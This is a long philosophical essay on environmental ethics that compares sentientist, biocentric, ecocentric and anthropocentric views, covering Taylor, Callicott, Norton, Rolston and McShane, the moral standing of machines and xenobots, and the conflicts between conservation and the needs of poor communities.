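Taylor thinks that someone who sees the world like this will find it appropriate to respect every wild organism for its own sake. His argument depends mainly on denying that humans are superior. People usually defend human superiority by pointing to reason or culture, but those are the excellences that matter in a human life. A cheetah needs speed more than it needs mathematics. This is a good answer to people who take human superiority for granted, but it doesn't show that all organisms are equal. Humans could not survive without insects, but this gives them a prudential reason to look after insects, which an anthropocentrist already has.

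Critics use the example of HIV to argue that something can have a good of its own without deserving respect. The virus can flourish or fail, but this seems to give nobody a reason to help it flourish. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but the same argument applies to the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A biocentrist can reply that the bacterium's good counts but the patient's counts for more. This reply is coherent, though a doctor who prescribes antibiotics does not seem to be overriding even a weak reason against doing so.

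The reply also needs to explain why the patient counts for more, and biocentrists disagree about this. Goodpaster separates whether a being counts from how much it counts, so he can say that a tree matters far less than a person. Robin Attfield also ranks persons above other organisms. Taylor, however, holds that all living things have equal inherent worth. Gene Spitler objected that killing a wildflower would then be as bad as killing a human being. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (Taylor, 1983) tries to answer this objection and three others. Taylor's fullest answer is in his book *Respect for Nature* (1986), which gives five priority principles for conflicts between people and wild organisms. These principles depend on a distinction between basic interests, which a being must satisfy to live and stay healthy, and nonbasic ones.

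1. Self-defence: people may destroy organisms that threaten their lives or health if they cannot reasonably avoid the danger.
2. Proportionality: people may not sacrifice the basic interests of wild organisms to nonbasic human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature, such as a taste for ivory ornaments or for hunting as a sport.
3. Minimum wrong: some nonbasic projects, such as building a library or an airport, harm wild organisms only as a side effect. People may pursue these if even those who respect nature would be unwilling to give them up, but they must choose the least harmful way.
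4. Distributive justice: if basic interests are at stake on both sides, each side should get a fair share of what it needs. People who would otherwise starve may kill for food.
5. Restitutive justice: people who harm wild organisms under the principles of minimum wrong or distributive justice owe compensation, for example by protecting habitat elsewhere.

These principles forbid much of what people now do, and they let the doctor prescribe antibiotics. But minimum wrong is hard to reconcile with equal worth. A city may clear a wood to build a library if it chooses the site carefully and restores a wetland afterwards. If it cleared an inhabited village, killed the villagers and compensated another village, nobody would call that the minimum wrong. Either the principle permits far too much or the trees count for less than the villagers. The second is more plausible, and Attfield accepts it,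 but a biocentrist who ranks living things has to justify the ranking, and if the justification is richer experience, then sentience matters most.

The principles do not settle the case of the goats either, because they concern conflicts between people and wild organisms, and no human interest is at stake. Elsewhere in the book Taylor tells people to remain neutral between predator and prey, and the same neutrality would apply to a goat and the shrub it eats. He might add that people owe the plants some restitution for bringing the goats, but the marksmen would make restitution by killing goats, which have done nothing wrong. Counting individuals would not help, since every grazing animal destroys thousands of plants in its lifetime and the count would justify killing them all. Although Taylor says a population has a good of its own, he defines this by the average good of its members, so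 the last plants of a species have no stronger claim than the same number of thistles.

### Ecosystems

Aldo Leopold's land ethic starts from the community. In *A Sand County Almanac* he calls land "a community" in the sense that ecologists use the word, and says that loving and respecting it extends ethics one step further. J. Baird Callicott turned this into an argument:

1. People have duties to the communities they belong to, as well as to the individual members.
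2. Ecology shows that humans belong to a community that also includes soils, waters, plants and animals.
3. Therefore, people have duties to that community and to its members.

Callicott supported the claim about duties with an account of moral feeling that he took from David Hume and Charles Darwin. Sympathy and loyalty evolved because they held human groups together, and people have extended them from the clan to the nation and then to humanity. He expected the same feelings to extend to a larger community once people learned from ecology that they live in one.

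John Passmore had already found a weakness in this appeal to community. Members of a human community usually share interests and recognise duties to one another, and neither is true of people and bacteria. Ecologists call the species in a place a community partly because some of them eat the others. Callicott can reply that a nation also has duties to infants, who recognise none, but even infants usually grow up to share in its life. The philosopher and theologian Holmes Rolston III argued more directly that it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of specimens that collectors already own. In his view, the wrong goes beyond the deaths of the butterflies because extinction also destroys genetic possibilities that no single insect contains.

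Ecocentrism clearly implies that somebody should shoot the goats, because they are destroying a community that exists nowhere else and there are plenty of goats elsewhere. Many conservationists would agree, and this is the theory's main attraction. But Attfield points out that it is unclear what makes something the same ecosystem over time, let alone what would preserve its "integrity". After a century the goats have their own place in the life of the island, and the Australian philosopher Freya Mathews argues that people should look for ways in which newcomers and older populations can live together, instead of trying to restore some imagined pristine state.

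The more serious problem with Callicott's 1980 theory is that it gave no reason to exempt humans from culling. He held that only the biotic community has intrinsic value, and that individuals have value as far as they contribute to its integrity, stability and beauty. People therefore had a duty to cull a white-tailed deer if the good of the community required it. But humans are members of the community too, and they do more damage than deer or goats. Regan called this "environmental fascism", and many critics thought the implication was enough to refute the theory.

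Callicott gave up the claim that only the community matters, accepted that individuals also have intrinsic value, and added two principles for ranking duties. The first is that duties from older and more intimate communities take precedence over those from more recent and impersonal ones, so family and humanity normally come before the land. The second is that duties from stronger interests take precedence over those from weaker ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a criticism by the philosopher Y. S. Lo that the two principles can conflict. If loggers want to cut an ancient forest for a modest profit, the first principle favours the loggers and the second favours the forest. Callicott needs a further rule to decide which principle prevails, and Lo found that he implicitly let stronger interests win. Callicott later accepted this suggestion but warned against expecting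 too much precision.

The revision answers the charge of fascism, because no reasonable ranking of interests lets the beauty of a meadow outweigh a human life. But it also makes the theory less decisive about culling goats to protect a plant community, the case it had handled well. A goat has a strong interest in staying alive, while Feinberg asked whether a plant community has interests at all, and Callicott himself uses the word "interests" only for lack of a better one. A defender of the cull can still argue that the community is irreplaceable, but so could a sentientist who values plant species the way people value paintings.

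### Could equal worth require killing people?

Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, describe a walker with excellent aim who is on a jungle trail at dusk when she sees a large animal attacking a human being. They think she should shoot the animal dead without stopping to reflect, and that she may regret the loss of a magnificent creature but has no cause for remorse. They argue that someone who took non-anthropocentrism seriously could not be so sure.

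They first criticize Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement. Naess said that all living things have, in principle, an equal right to "live and blossom", and that people may interfere destructively with other life only to satisfy vital needs. The walker's own vital needs are not at stake, so perhaps she should do nothing. If she also considers that large predators are scarce and people are numerous, she might even conclude that she should shoot the human being. Lynch and Wells call someone who reasons this way an "ecopath". They argue only that Naess's principles do not rule this out, not that he would have approved. Naess weakened his position in the 1980s, when he stopped saying that the flourishing of all living things has equal value.

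Abandoning equality creates a different problem. The Australian philosopher Warwick Fox, a follower of Naess, gave organisms more weight the greater their capacity for rich experience. Lynch and Wells ask how he would weigh an intelligent wolf against a human being who is old, badly disabled and slow of mind. They find it horrifying that anyone would have to compare the two, and they see a resemblance to Nazi eugenics. They think the only way to avoid the comparison is to give human beings priority simply because they are human.

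The objection to Naess assumes that the walker can consider only the worth of the two lives. But someone who believes that all organisms have equal worth could still save a member of her own species first, out of the kind of loyalty that Bernard Williams defended. Callicott's ranking of communities allows this, and Taylor's principle of self-defence extends naturally to defending others. Fox's position is harder to defend because, although loyalty may determine whom the walker should rescue, Fox would still have to say that the disabled person matters less than the wolf. Any sentientist who grades lives by mental capacity faces the same difficulty.

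Even if Lynch and Wells are right, they have not shown that only humans have moral standing. They defend the Greater Value Thesis and accept that people have obligations to animals, such as not making them suffer needlessly. However, they deny that wild nature as such has moral value. They think it has aesthetic value, which calls for quiet, respectful attention instead of immediate action. Beauty can sometimes outweigh other claims, as when a new national park keeps out people who enjoy driving there, and they say that no formula settles such conflicts.

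This works better for the park than for the island. The drivers lose only a pastime, but Lynch and Wells would have to justify killing the goats for the sake of beauty. The plants may not be beautiful, and a botanist who wants to save a drab sedge usually isn't doing it for the plant's looks.

### Does a machine have a good of its own?

Sentientists exclude ordinary machines because machines do not feel. (Whether an AI system ever could is a separate question.) Biocentrists and ecocentrists cannot use that reason, because trees and rivers presumably do not feel either. The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson made this problem central to *A Refutation of Environmental Ethics* (1990). She argued that anyone who finds value in non-sentient nature will be unable to exclude machines, since a car, like a plant, does better in some conditions than in others.

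Nelson (1993), in *A Defense of Environmental Ethics*, lists Thompson's three tests for any ethic: it must be consistent, it must not be vacuous, and it must make moral questions decidable. An ethic that gives standing to everything fails at least one of these, since it gives no guidance about what to protect. Thompson would limit standing to beings with a point of view. Nelson answers that her proposal fails her own tests, and that an ethic of this kind has contributed to the environmental crisis. Plumwood (1991), in *Ethics and Instrumentalism*, concedes that some of the difficulties Thompson raises are real, such as how to tell where one natural thing ends and another begins, but thinks a wider environmental philosophy can deal with them. Neither reply alone explains why a car should lack moral standing.

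Goodpaster and Attfield say that a car has no good of its own. Oil is good for a car only because it helps the car do what drivers want. If nobody wanted to drive again, nothing, not even rust, would be bad for the car. Goodpaster contrasts the usefulness of "mere things" with the well-being of a living organism. Taylor was more cautious, and in 1981 he left open whether goal-directed, self-regulating machines have a good of their own. He added in a footnote that people might come to give moral consideration to machines that work as human brains do.

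The American philosopher John Basl attacks the contrast between living things and artefacts in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). Biocentrists must explain what makes some outcomes good for a plant, which wants nothing. They usually appeal to its history of selection. A plant has roots because roots that took up water helped earlier plants to survive and reproduce, so taking up water is what roots are for, and a plant whose roots fail is doing badly. But artefacts have such histories too, because manufacturers keep making brakes that work like the earlier ones that stopped cars. If a history of selection gives the plant a good of its own, it should give the car one as well.

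Basl rejects the obvious reply that the car's purposes belong to its makers, because he thinks it confuses where a purpose comes from with whose purpose it is. Plant breeders have shaped wheat for human ends for thousands of years, yet a drought is still bad for the wheat. Biocentrists can hardly deny this. Taylor says that organisms whose origin and surroundings humans control have a good of their own in the same sense as wild ones.

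A better reply is that organisms maintain themselves. Goodpaster cites a definition of a living system as one that preserves its order by taking in energy through metabolism and by adjusting to its surroundings. A wheat plant builds and repairs its own body, while a car needs a mechanic. *What is sentience?* similarly separates plants from "mere objects" such as rocks and machines because plants metabolise, grow, adapt and reproduce. But a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery runs out comes a little closer to the definition than a car does, and an engineer could go further by building a robot that replaced its own worn parts. It is hard to believe that this ability would give the robot moral standing.

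Basl concludes that neither plants nor artefacts have moral standing, and that sentientism is right. A biocentrist can resist, but each way of doing so raises a problem. She can accept that cars have standing and say that it weighs almost nothing, but then it is not clear what standing amounts to, or why a plant's should weigh more. Or she can use Taylor's distinction between a good and inherent worth, grant the car a good, and reserve inherent worth for members of the Earth's community of life. Trees then count because they are members rather than because they have a good of their own, and she has to explain why this community is the one that matters, just as the Routleys asked defenders of the human species to explain why that species is the one that matters.

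Ecocentrists also have trouble excluding technology. If rivers and rocks count because they are part of the environment, so should technology, which is now part of it too. The philosopher Migle Laukyte has used deep ecology to argue this for AI systems. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, in *Consider the Xenobot*, sympathise with her aim but doubt the argument, because deep ecology values rivers and rocks for having arisen independently of human beings. They also report Benjamin Hale's objection that an artefact's materials already counted morally as natural things, so giving the artefact standing would count them twice. That objection seems hasty, because it would also apply to a tree, which is made of water and air that existed before it.

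### Information as the boundary

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts the conclusion that Thompson thought absurd. His theory of information ethics, which he developed from the late 1990s and set out at length in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), gives some moral standing to everything that exists. His argument extends the move from sentience to life. Biocentrists describe a goat and a shrub in general enough terms that both are organisms, whether or not they feel. Floridi uses a still more general description, under which goats, shrubs, cars and computer files are all informational entities, meaning structured bundles of data with certain properties and behaviour. He holds that each has at least minimal worth, and therefore an initial claim to persist and flourish as the kind of thing it is. Together they make up what he calls the infosphere.

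The basic evil in this theory is what Floridi calls entropy, by which he means any destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational entities, not the quantity that physicists measure. He derives four laws from this: people ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, ought to prevent it, ought to remove it, and ought to promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the infosphere as a whole.

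Floridi's example is a boy who amuses himself in a dump by throwing stones at the windscreens of abandoned cars. Nobody will ever use the cars or miss them. Floridi expects readers to feel that the boy does something wrong, and says his theory can explain why: the boy destroys things for no reason. The case resembles the last man thought experiment, with scrap in place of wildlife, but it is much weaker. Most people would worry about the broken glass or what the boy might break next, and they may not object at all if he is merely bored.

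Critics object that a theory which gives standing to everything cannot guide anybody. A computer virus is an informational entity, and so is the file it destroys. Floridi replies that each entity's initial claim is very weak and that people may override it whenever this leaves the infosphere better off, so they may delete the virus because it destroys other entities. This is reasonable, but everything now depends on judging what makes the infosphere better, a problem similar to the one ecocentrists have with the integrity of an ecosystem. In the island case, the theory gives weight to the goats, the plants, the pattern of species and even the marksmen's rifles. It would probably favour the cull, because losing a unique plant community impoverishes the world more than losing some goats. But the goats' pain would matter only as damage to informational entities, which leaves out what most people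 think is bad about pain.

### Xenobots

The arguments so far have relied on clear examples of organisms and machines, but a xenobot is not clearly either. To make one, researchers use a computer program that generates designs for a tiny body, tests them on a task such as moving, and improves the best over many rounds. They then build the winning design from stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj describe versions from 2021 that moved through water, healed after injury, behaved as a group and produced copies of themselves. Researchers hope later versions will clean up pollution or deliver medicine, though they admit that xenobots cannot yet do anything so useful and may never be a practical technology.

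If a biologist has finished an experiment and wants to throw away a dish of them, a sentientist will ask whether they feel anything. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj think it unlikely, in which case the biologist may empty the dish. If Godfrey-Smith is right that experience exists in faint forms outside the obvious cases, a sentientist might want to be more careful, but would still ask the same question.

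Xenobots are a harder case for biocentrism. They consist of living cells, they repair themselves, and injury seems to be bad for them, so they probably qualify as living systems on Goodpaster's definition. But while their cells evolved in frogs, a computer program selected their body shape for its ability to move. A biocentrist who says that this origin does not matter has accepted Basl's point about artefacts. One who says that it does matter must deny that a drifting xenobot is failing at anything, even though it heals its wounds as an animal does. She can still appeal to self-maintenance, which includes the xenobot and excludes the car. Xenobots thus make history look like a weaker basis for moral standing and self-maintenance a stronger one, but biocentrists must still explain why self-maintenance should matter morally in something that feels nothing.

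Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj suggest that, under ecocentrism, xenobots could deserve moral consideration if they came to support an ecosystem, for example by removing pollution. But a water filter could also do this, and being useful to an ecosystem gives a thing only instrumental value.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj find the strongest support for xenobots' moral standing in a wider criterion. On this criterion, it is enough that xenobots exist as physical individuals that people can damage or destroy. Other philosophers of technology look instead to how people relate to a robot. The criterion is close to Floridi's, although Hoły-Łuczaj has elsewhere excluded digital objects because they have no physical integrity to lose. Once xenobots have standing, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj say, people should take account of everything xenobots can do, including healing, moving and reproducing, without first deciding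 whether they are alive, which avoids a dispute about definitions. But a stick of chalk also exists and can break, so on this criterion anyone who snaps it does something to the chalk that needs a justification.

They conclude that it is wrong to stop xenobots from exercising their capacities without a good reason. They deliberately leave aside how much xenobots count compared with other beings. This matters to the biologist because, if xenobots count for very little, wanting a clean dish is a good enough reason to stop them.

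## Is a human-centred ethic enough to protect nature?

Theories that extend moral standing beyond human beings differ on the moral status of goats and trees, and most of them make it hard to determine how much anything nonhuman should count. The American philosopher Bryan Norton thinks environmentalists can do without these theories. In his view, a human-centred ethic gives people enough reason to protect nature if it accounts for everything they value, including things that can't be bought or sold.

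### How nature can change what people want

Suppose a farmer inherits land with a swamp on it. The swamp breeds mosquitoes and his tractor gets stuck at its edge, so he asks a contractor what it would cost to drain it. He can't afford it that year. In the meantime, his daughter persuades him to take her canoeing there. He learns to tell one heron from another, and a neighbour explains that the swamp holds back floodwater that would otherwise cover the road. Two years later he has the money, but he no longer wants to drain the swamp because he would miss it.

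Norton describes such changes with a distinction he drew in 1984 between felt and considered preferences. A felt preference is any desire or need that some experience can satisfy at least for a while, such as the farmer's wish to be rid of the mosquitoes. A considered preference is one the farmer would express after careful thought, having checked that it fits a view of the world he has good reason to accept. That view includes what he knows about floods and herons as well as his moral and aesthetic ideals.

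Strong anthropocentrism, as Norton defines it, explains all value by the satisfaction of people's felt preferences, so a swamp is valuable only to the extent that it gives people what they want. Weak anthropocentrism also counts considered preferences and the ideals that help people form them. In *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, Norton (2008) describes weak anthropocentrists as people who base policy on the full range of human values, not just economic ones.

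On the weak view, the swamp is valuable to the farmer because he enjoys it and because his evenings there have led him to question what he used to want. Norton calls the second kind of value transformative. The course notes *Ben Minteer* compare it with an evening at a classical concert, which may change a person's taste in music. Minteer explains in *Unity among Environmentalists?* that the idea let people criticise a purely economic view of nature without claiming that nature has intrinsic value, because they could appeal to other things that people gain from it.

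But the farmer's new preference may be different from his old one without being better. The contractor might reflect for just as long and still want to drain the swamp. Morito (1995) argues in *Value, Metaphysics, and Anthropocentrism* that anyone who bases environmental values on human preferences or traditions may end up justifying destruction. People have admired destructive strength for as long as they have admired scenery. Americans made a folk hero of Paul Bunyan, a giant lumberjack who levelled forests, and Morito reports that operators of earth-moving machines often describe flattening a grove of trees as an aesthetic experience that they value apart from the pay.

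Norton can reply that the contractor has forgotten future people, to whom the present generation owes a healthy environment. That duty is a good reason not to drain every swamp, but it does not show that the farmer has better taste than the contractor. Experience can also weaken an interest in nature as well as strengthen it, and a child who spends every weekend at a shopping centre may lose interest in herons. To call one change an improvement and the other a loss, Norton needs a standard that does not come from the changed preferences.

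### The convergence hypothesis

Norton's best-known claim is the convergence hypothesis, which he set out in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991). It holds that someone who considers the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies "that can also be accepted by an advocate of a consistent and reasonable nonanthropocentrism" (quoted in Rolston, *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*). Minteer treats it as a conditional prediction that if one person is a consistent weak anthropocentrist and another consistently believes that nature has intrinsic value, they will support the same environmental policies. Norton's reason is that everything either of them cares about depends on ecosystems staying healthy over many generations. For example, herons need the swamp, so the farmer's great-grandchildren can enjoy them only if it survives.

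Norton gives the example of American duck hunters and bird-watchers, who want different things from a swamp but both campaign to protect it once they learn how much migrating waterfowl depend on it. He concludes that environmentalists should argue in terms of what people owe to future people, which he thinks avoids the philosophical problems of intrinsic value and works better in practice. American law already uses similar terms. Minteer points out that the section of the Clean Water Act regulating the destruction of wetlands refers to flood hazards, recreation, navigation and water supply, not to any interests of the wetland itself.

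People who agree on one environmental policy may disagree on the next. Norton describes two environmentalists who campaign together against a strip mine in a wilderness, one because the place is sacred and the other because people enjoy visiting it. Once the mine is stopped, the one who values visits may want a larger car park, and the other will oppose it. Both could be weak anthropocentrists, since a sense of the sacred is also a human value. A broad human-centred ethic may therefore not determine a single set of policies, regardless of how it compares with a nature-centred one.

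Norton says evidence could refute the hypothesis, but surveys have tested it only indirectly. Manning, Valliere and Minteer (1999), in *Values, Ethics, and Attitudes Toward National Forest Management*, asked Vermont residents about the Green Mountain National Forest. Respondents held a variety of environmental ethics, some anthropocentric and others biocentric or ecocentric. They cared most about the forest's nonmaterial values and supported ecosystem management, which means managing the forest as a whole system and not only as a source of timber. This is roughly what Norton would predict. But environmental values and ethics together explained about 60 per cent of the variation in attitudes to managing the forest. That figure would be surprisingly high if people's ethics made no difference to the policies they favoured, unless the values accounted for nearly all of it.

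Billet and colleagues (2024), in *Political Common Ground on Preserving Nature*, asked liberals and conservatives why they wanted to protect nature. A computer analysis of 1,544 people's written answers found twelve main motives. Both groups most often mentioned human survival, duties to future generations and the beauty of nature, though they differed over climate risks and religious stewardship. A second study, which gave 796 people a questionnaire, had similar results. A weak anthropocentrist could hold all three of the most common motives, which supports Norton's advice about how to win people over. However, the researchers compared political groups, and a conservative and a liberal may both care about nature's beauty without either believing that nature has intrinsic value.

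Surveys may be the wrong kind of test, because the hypothesis concerns people who hold one of two ethics consistently, and Norton himself cites research by Minteer and Manning to show that most people are pluralists who draw no sharp line between kinds of value. A researcher looking for consistent advocates would have to decide who counts as one. Rolston sees the danger in this. Foresters and wilderness campaigners in the Pacific Northwest disagree about policy, so Norton has to appeal to more enlightened foresters, who think that future people's claim to owls outweighs cutting and replanting. If any anthropocentrist who would drain the swamp can be dismissed as not yet enlightened enough, and any ecocentrist who rejects Norton's policies as unreasonable, no disagreement could refute the hypothesis.

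### Ducks and flies

Suppose hunters shoot ducks over the farmer's swamp. Their spent lead shot falls into the water, where ducks swallow it as grit for their gizzards and slowly die of lead poisoning. According to Rolston, this once killed two to three million ducks and geese a year, but the total population hardly changed because ducks breed quickly. Steel shot would have prevented the deaths, but hunters and weapons manufacturers resisted it for decades because it cost a little more and wore out gun barrels a little faster. The long-term health of the swamp gave them no reason to switch. Rolston thinks the change happened because some people believed the ducks' suffering mattered.

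A weak anthropocentrist could answer that decent people, on reflection, do not want ducks to die in pain. If that is because they care about the ducks, they value the ducks' welfare for its own sake, and their ethic is human-centred only in the harmless sense that humans do the valuing. If they object only because the sight of suffering upsets or coarsens them, they have no reason to worry about ducks that die unseen. Weak anthropocentrism therefore permits the lead unless it stops being about human benefit, in which case it reaches the same conclusion about the ducks as sentientism.

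Species that nobody expects to use are harder for a human-centred ethic to protect. The Delhi Sands flower-loving fly, which lives in California, stood in the way of a hospital and an industrial development that would have brought twenty thousand jobs. A state senator said, "I'm for people, not for flies." Rolston predicts that Norton would defend the fly by appealing to a human birthright to hear it buzz, because Norton had said something similar about wolves. Norton could argue more seriously that extinction is permanent and nobody knows what later generations will learn from a species. But the same is true of thousands of insects, and most people would not give up a hospital for so small a chance of learning something from one of them.

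Someone who believes the fly's species has a claim of its own has a reason to protect it that does not depend on this chance, but she may still decide that the hospital matters more. Whether the two ethics lead to different policies therefore depends on how much weight the claim carries. Rolston does not specify that weight in his example, nor does Norton in his hypothesis.

Norton claims that the interests of humans and other species usually converge. Rolston replies that species whose interests do not converge with ours will then need defenders who do not rely on human interests. Minteer reports that J. Baird Callicott called Norton's prediction "dead wrong". *Why Norton's Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics* (Westra, 1997) argues that weak anthropocentrism has no answer to the difficult cases, which Westra thinks require an ethic of ecological integrity.

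### Can an anthropocentrist love a wolf?

In *Anthropocentrism vs. Nonanthropocentrism*, McShane (2007) grants for the sake of argument the convergence hypothesis, which holds that human-centred and non-human-centred ethics recommend the same environmental policies. McShane still objects to anthropocentrism because ethics also concerns how people should feel, and people who act alike may feel very differently. Anthropocentrism, as McShane uses the word, is the view that the nonhuman world has value only as far as it serves human interests. If a farmer says he loves a swamp but values it only for what it gives him and his family, the second claim casts doubt on the first, as it would if he were talking about a friend. Anyone who thinks that love, respect or awe is a fitting response to some part of nature therefore has a reason to be dissatisfied with anthropocentrism, even if it never leads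 to a bad policy.

Norton answered that McShane relied on a sharp division between intrinsic and instrumental value. He regards this division as a leftover from Descartes, who separated the world into spirit and inert matter, and he thinks people value nature in too many ways for the division to be useful. He also said that weak anthropocentrists can obviously love nature. He has loved wolves all his life, has worked to restore their habitat, and loves his dog Max, but he does not think wolves or dogs have value independent of human valuing. Unlike the false friend, a person who protects wolves so that others can love them after his death is not selfish. Norton compared his critics to people who insist that everyone is selfish and explain away every heroic act, a comparison the Routleys had used against the other side.

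McShane (2008) replied to Norton in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* that her argument did not need the distinction he attacked. It needs only the difference between caring about something for what it can do for us and caring about it for other reasons. People use this distinction whenever they say that a man does not love his girlfriend but is using her. McShane agreed that it would be silly to deny that Norton loves his dog, but claimed that his love conflicts with his theory. The pleasure of future people gives him a reason to preserve the wolves, but it is not what he loves about them. McShane thinks he missed this because he treats emotions as motives, and so mistakes a question about feelings for one about what those feelings lead people to do.

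McShane concedes that Norton has described a harder case than hers. He says that he loves the wolves and that their value lies in what they do for *other people*. This is less suspicious than the farmer's remark, since we can love a woman for her kindness even though it mostly benefits others. But if a man claimed to respect a woman and then said that her whole value lay in how well she served men's interests, we would doubt his respect. McShane leaves the question open, but suggests that Norton could delete the word "human" from his definition of weak anthropocentrism and use observation to determine which beings have preferences of the relevant kind.

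As she says herself, none of this proves that anthropocentrism is false. An anthropocentrist could conclude that awe at a wild animal is a mistake, and try to feel it less. Norton cannot accept that conclusion, because he insists that his love of wolves is genuine and wants other people to share it. His better defence is that he also loves Van Gogh's paintings without supposing that they have value apart from human beings. This example shows that we can love something whose value depends on us, but not that we can love something *only* for the good it does us. People who love a Van Gogh usually talk about the painting rather than how it benefits them.

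### Moving the goalposts

Norton opens *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* with an encounter on a Florida beach, where a girl and her mother were collecting live sand dollars, flat relatives of the sea urchin, to kill and bleach. The mother made some into ornaments and sold the rest to a craft shop for a nickel each. Norton wanted to object but could not find the words. Rolston thinks Norton's theory had left him with nothing persuasive to say. Rolston imagines Norton telling the mother that respect for living creatures would enlarge her character, and the mother replying that her shell work has won prizes and raised her self-worth. Rolston thinks Norton could give her a reason to see the sand dollars differently only by pointing to the animals themselves, as living things with a good of their own.

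This would also supply the standard that Norton lacked in the case of the farmer and the contractor. The farmer's new preference is better because he has noticed something true about the swamp and its herons, not because it is new or he has thought about it for longer. Norton could accept that noticing matters, since considered preferences have to fit the facts. But the contractor may know the same facts, so Rolston has to add that a heron's or a sand dollar's good matters morally, which an observer cannot see as he sees that the animal is alive.

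Rolston also suspects Norton of redefining human interests whenever nature needs protecting. In Rolston's version, Norton tells sheep farmers who think they want sheep that they have sacrificed a "birthright of wildness", and that they should have wanted their grandchildren to shiver in sleeping bags when wolves howl. Rolston complains that this keeps changing what counts as a human interest until nothing people do for wildlife could count as a sacrifice. He would not have appealed to slave owners' self-interest to persuade them to free their slaves, even though he thinks the American South became more prosperous after losing the Civil War.

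Rolston is unfair to call Norton's ethic self-interest, since someone who protects wolves for unborn strangers gains little from it. But the comparison with slavery doesn't depend on that charge. An owner who freed his slaves only for the sake of other white people's grandchildren would also have ignored the wrong done to the slaves. The comparison does assume that animals can be wronged, which anthropocentrists deny. The comparison is more convincing for wolves than for sand dollars, which have no brain.

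Motives can also affect policy. Rolston describes two men who protect whales, one because he admires them and the other because he runs a tour boat. When the whales become too scarce to attract tourists, only the first still has a reason to protect them. A weak anthropocentrist has more reasons than the boat owner, but the example suggests that feelings and policies are harder to separate than they seem in McShane's argument, which takes convergence for granted. Rolston admits that he would fall back on Norton's arguments to defend wetlands before a state legislature. He ends by wondering whether he and Norton are converging after all, because he thinks that appreciating wild things for their own sake is part of a good human life.

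Norton later lost interest in defending either side. By 2005 he was calling the hypothesis a "patch" on the old division between human-centred and nature-centred ethics. He thought it was useful only until people stopped thinking in those terms, as he hoped they would.

### Fear and restraint

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the human species, but he did not think this loyalty settled how people should treat nature. In the essay *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, he grants that the answers to environmental questions have to make sense to human beings. He does not think it follows that the policies people choose should favour only human beings, or that a ruined valley is bad only because people dislike looking at it.

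Williams traces part of our restraint towards nature to Promethean fear, named after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. It is the fear of treating too lightly something old and powerful that we did not make. This fear might make the farmer hesitate to drain the swamp even if he gave no thought to the herons' interests or his grandchildren's enjoyment. His concern would be human in origin, but it would not rest on benefits to anyone. The dispute between Norton and Rolston leaves out this possibility, because both look for someone or something whose good justifies the restraint.

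Fear is an uncertain guide, however, since people have also felt that surgery or vaccination interfered with nature. Grau quotes Williams's complaint, in the same essay, that philosophers too often tell people they have no right to some of their thoughts, when philosophy could also show them that they do. That is a reason not to give up awe or fear just because no accepted theory explains it. But the machine operator who enjoys flattening trees could defend that enjoyment in the same way, so people still have to judge which of their feelings to trust.

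### The tigers and the poor

Protecting nature can make life harder for people who have very little. Royal Chitwan National Park, in the lowlands of Nepal, is a refuge for Bengal tigers. In 1991, according to Rolston, 8.6 million people lived in the surrounding region, half of them desperately poor. Soldiers keep them from settling or grazing cattle in the park, and they may cut thatching grass there on only a few days a year. Some tourist income goes to village committees, but Rolston expects that local people would vote the tigers out if they could. He still supports the park, and says he could not justify it unless tigers had intrinsic value. He adds that opening the park would not end the poverty, because unjust institutions cause it.

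The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha attacked this kind of environmentalism in 1989, calling talk of anthropocentrism beside the point at best and "a dangerous obfuscation" at worst. Palmblad (2026) takes up this remark in *The Inhuman Condition*, arguing that ecological damage harms the world's poor most and that critics hide this when they blame a selfish humanity. He also cites a review by the philosopher Laÿna Droz, who found that most critics either leave anthropocentrism undefined or define it in very different ways, yet tend to hold it responsible for the ecological crisis. Palmblad thinks anthropocentrism has become a scapegoat for an economic system that harms both people and other species.

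Palmblad proposes an "ecological anthropocentrism" that puts humans at the centre morally but recognises them as organisms that depend on their surroundings. He says that if people really cared about all human beings, present and future, they would have to care for the planet too. His example is yellow fever, where the assumption that only humans caught the disease long held back efforts to understand and fight it, so even people who cared only about humans needed to pay attention to other animals. Palmblad also thinks that asking people to put humans second has failed to persuade them, and has left many poorer Americans feeling that environmentalists ignore their troubles.

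Hayward had made a similar complaint about blaming humanity in general, and Helen Kopnina and colleagues answered him in *Anthropocentrism: More than Just a Misunderstood Problem* (2018). They agree with parts of his case but argue that redefining anthropocentrism draws attention away from conduct that puts people first at the planet's expense. They also warn that other species will wait indefinitely if societies must correct human inequalities before protecting biodiversity. They doubt that self-love is an adequate basis for concern about nature, because human-centred motives help only where people see a direct benefit to themselves.

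The warning about waiting does not apply to Palmblad, who wants to deal with both kinds of harm at once because he thinks they have the same causes. The last objection is right about the fly's prospects but too strong against Norton, whose weak anthropocentrists act for people not yet born. The first objection has more force against Palmblad. A critic of anthropocentrism can agree with everything he says about who causes pollution and who suffers from it, and still ask whether a tiger matters for its own sake. Redefining anthropocentrism to include care for the nonhuman world does not answer that question.

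It also gives little help in Chitwan, where hungry families could use the land that the tigers need. Katz and Oechsli (1993), in *Moving beyond Anthropocentrism*, use a similar conflict over the Amazon rainforest to argue for the opposite of Palmblad's conclusion. They think that neither utility nor justice can resolve the problem while only human interests count, and that the case for preserving the forest must rest on nature's own moral standing. But even if the tigers have a claim, we still have to decide who should bear the burden of meeting it. Rolston moves too quickly from one to the other, because a claim on humanity as a whole is no reason to put most of the burden on the families who live beside the park.

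## What does another creature's point of view tell us about what we owe it?

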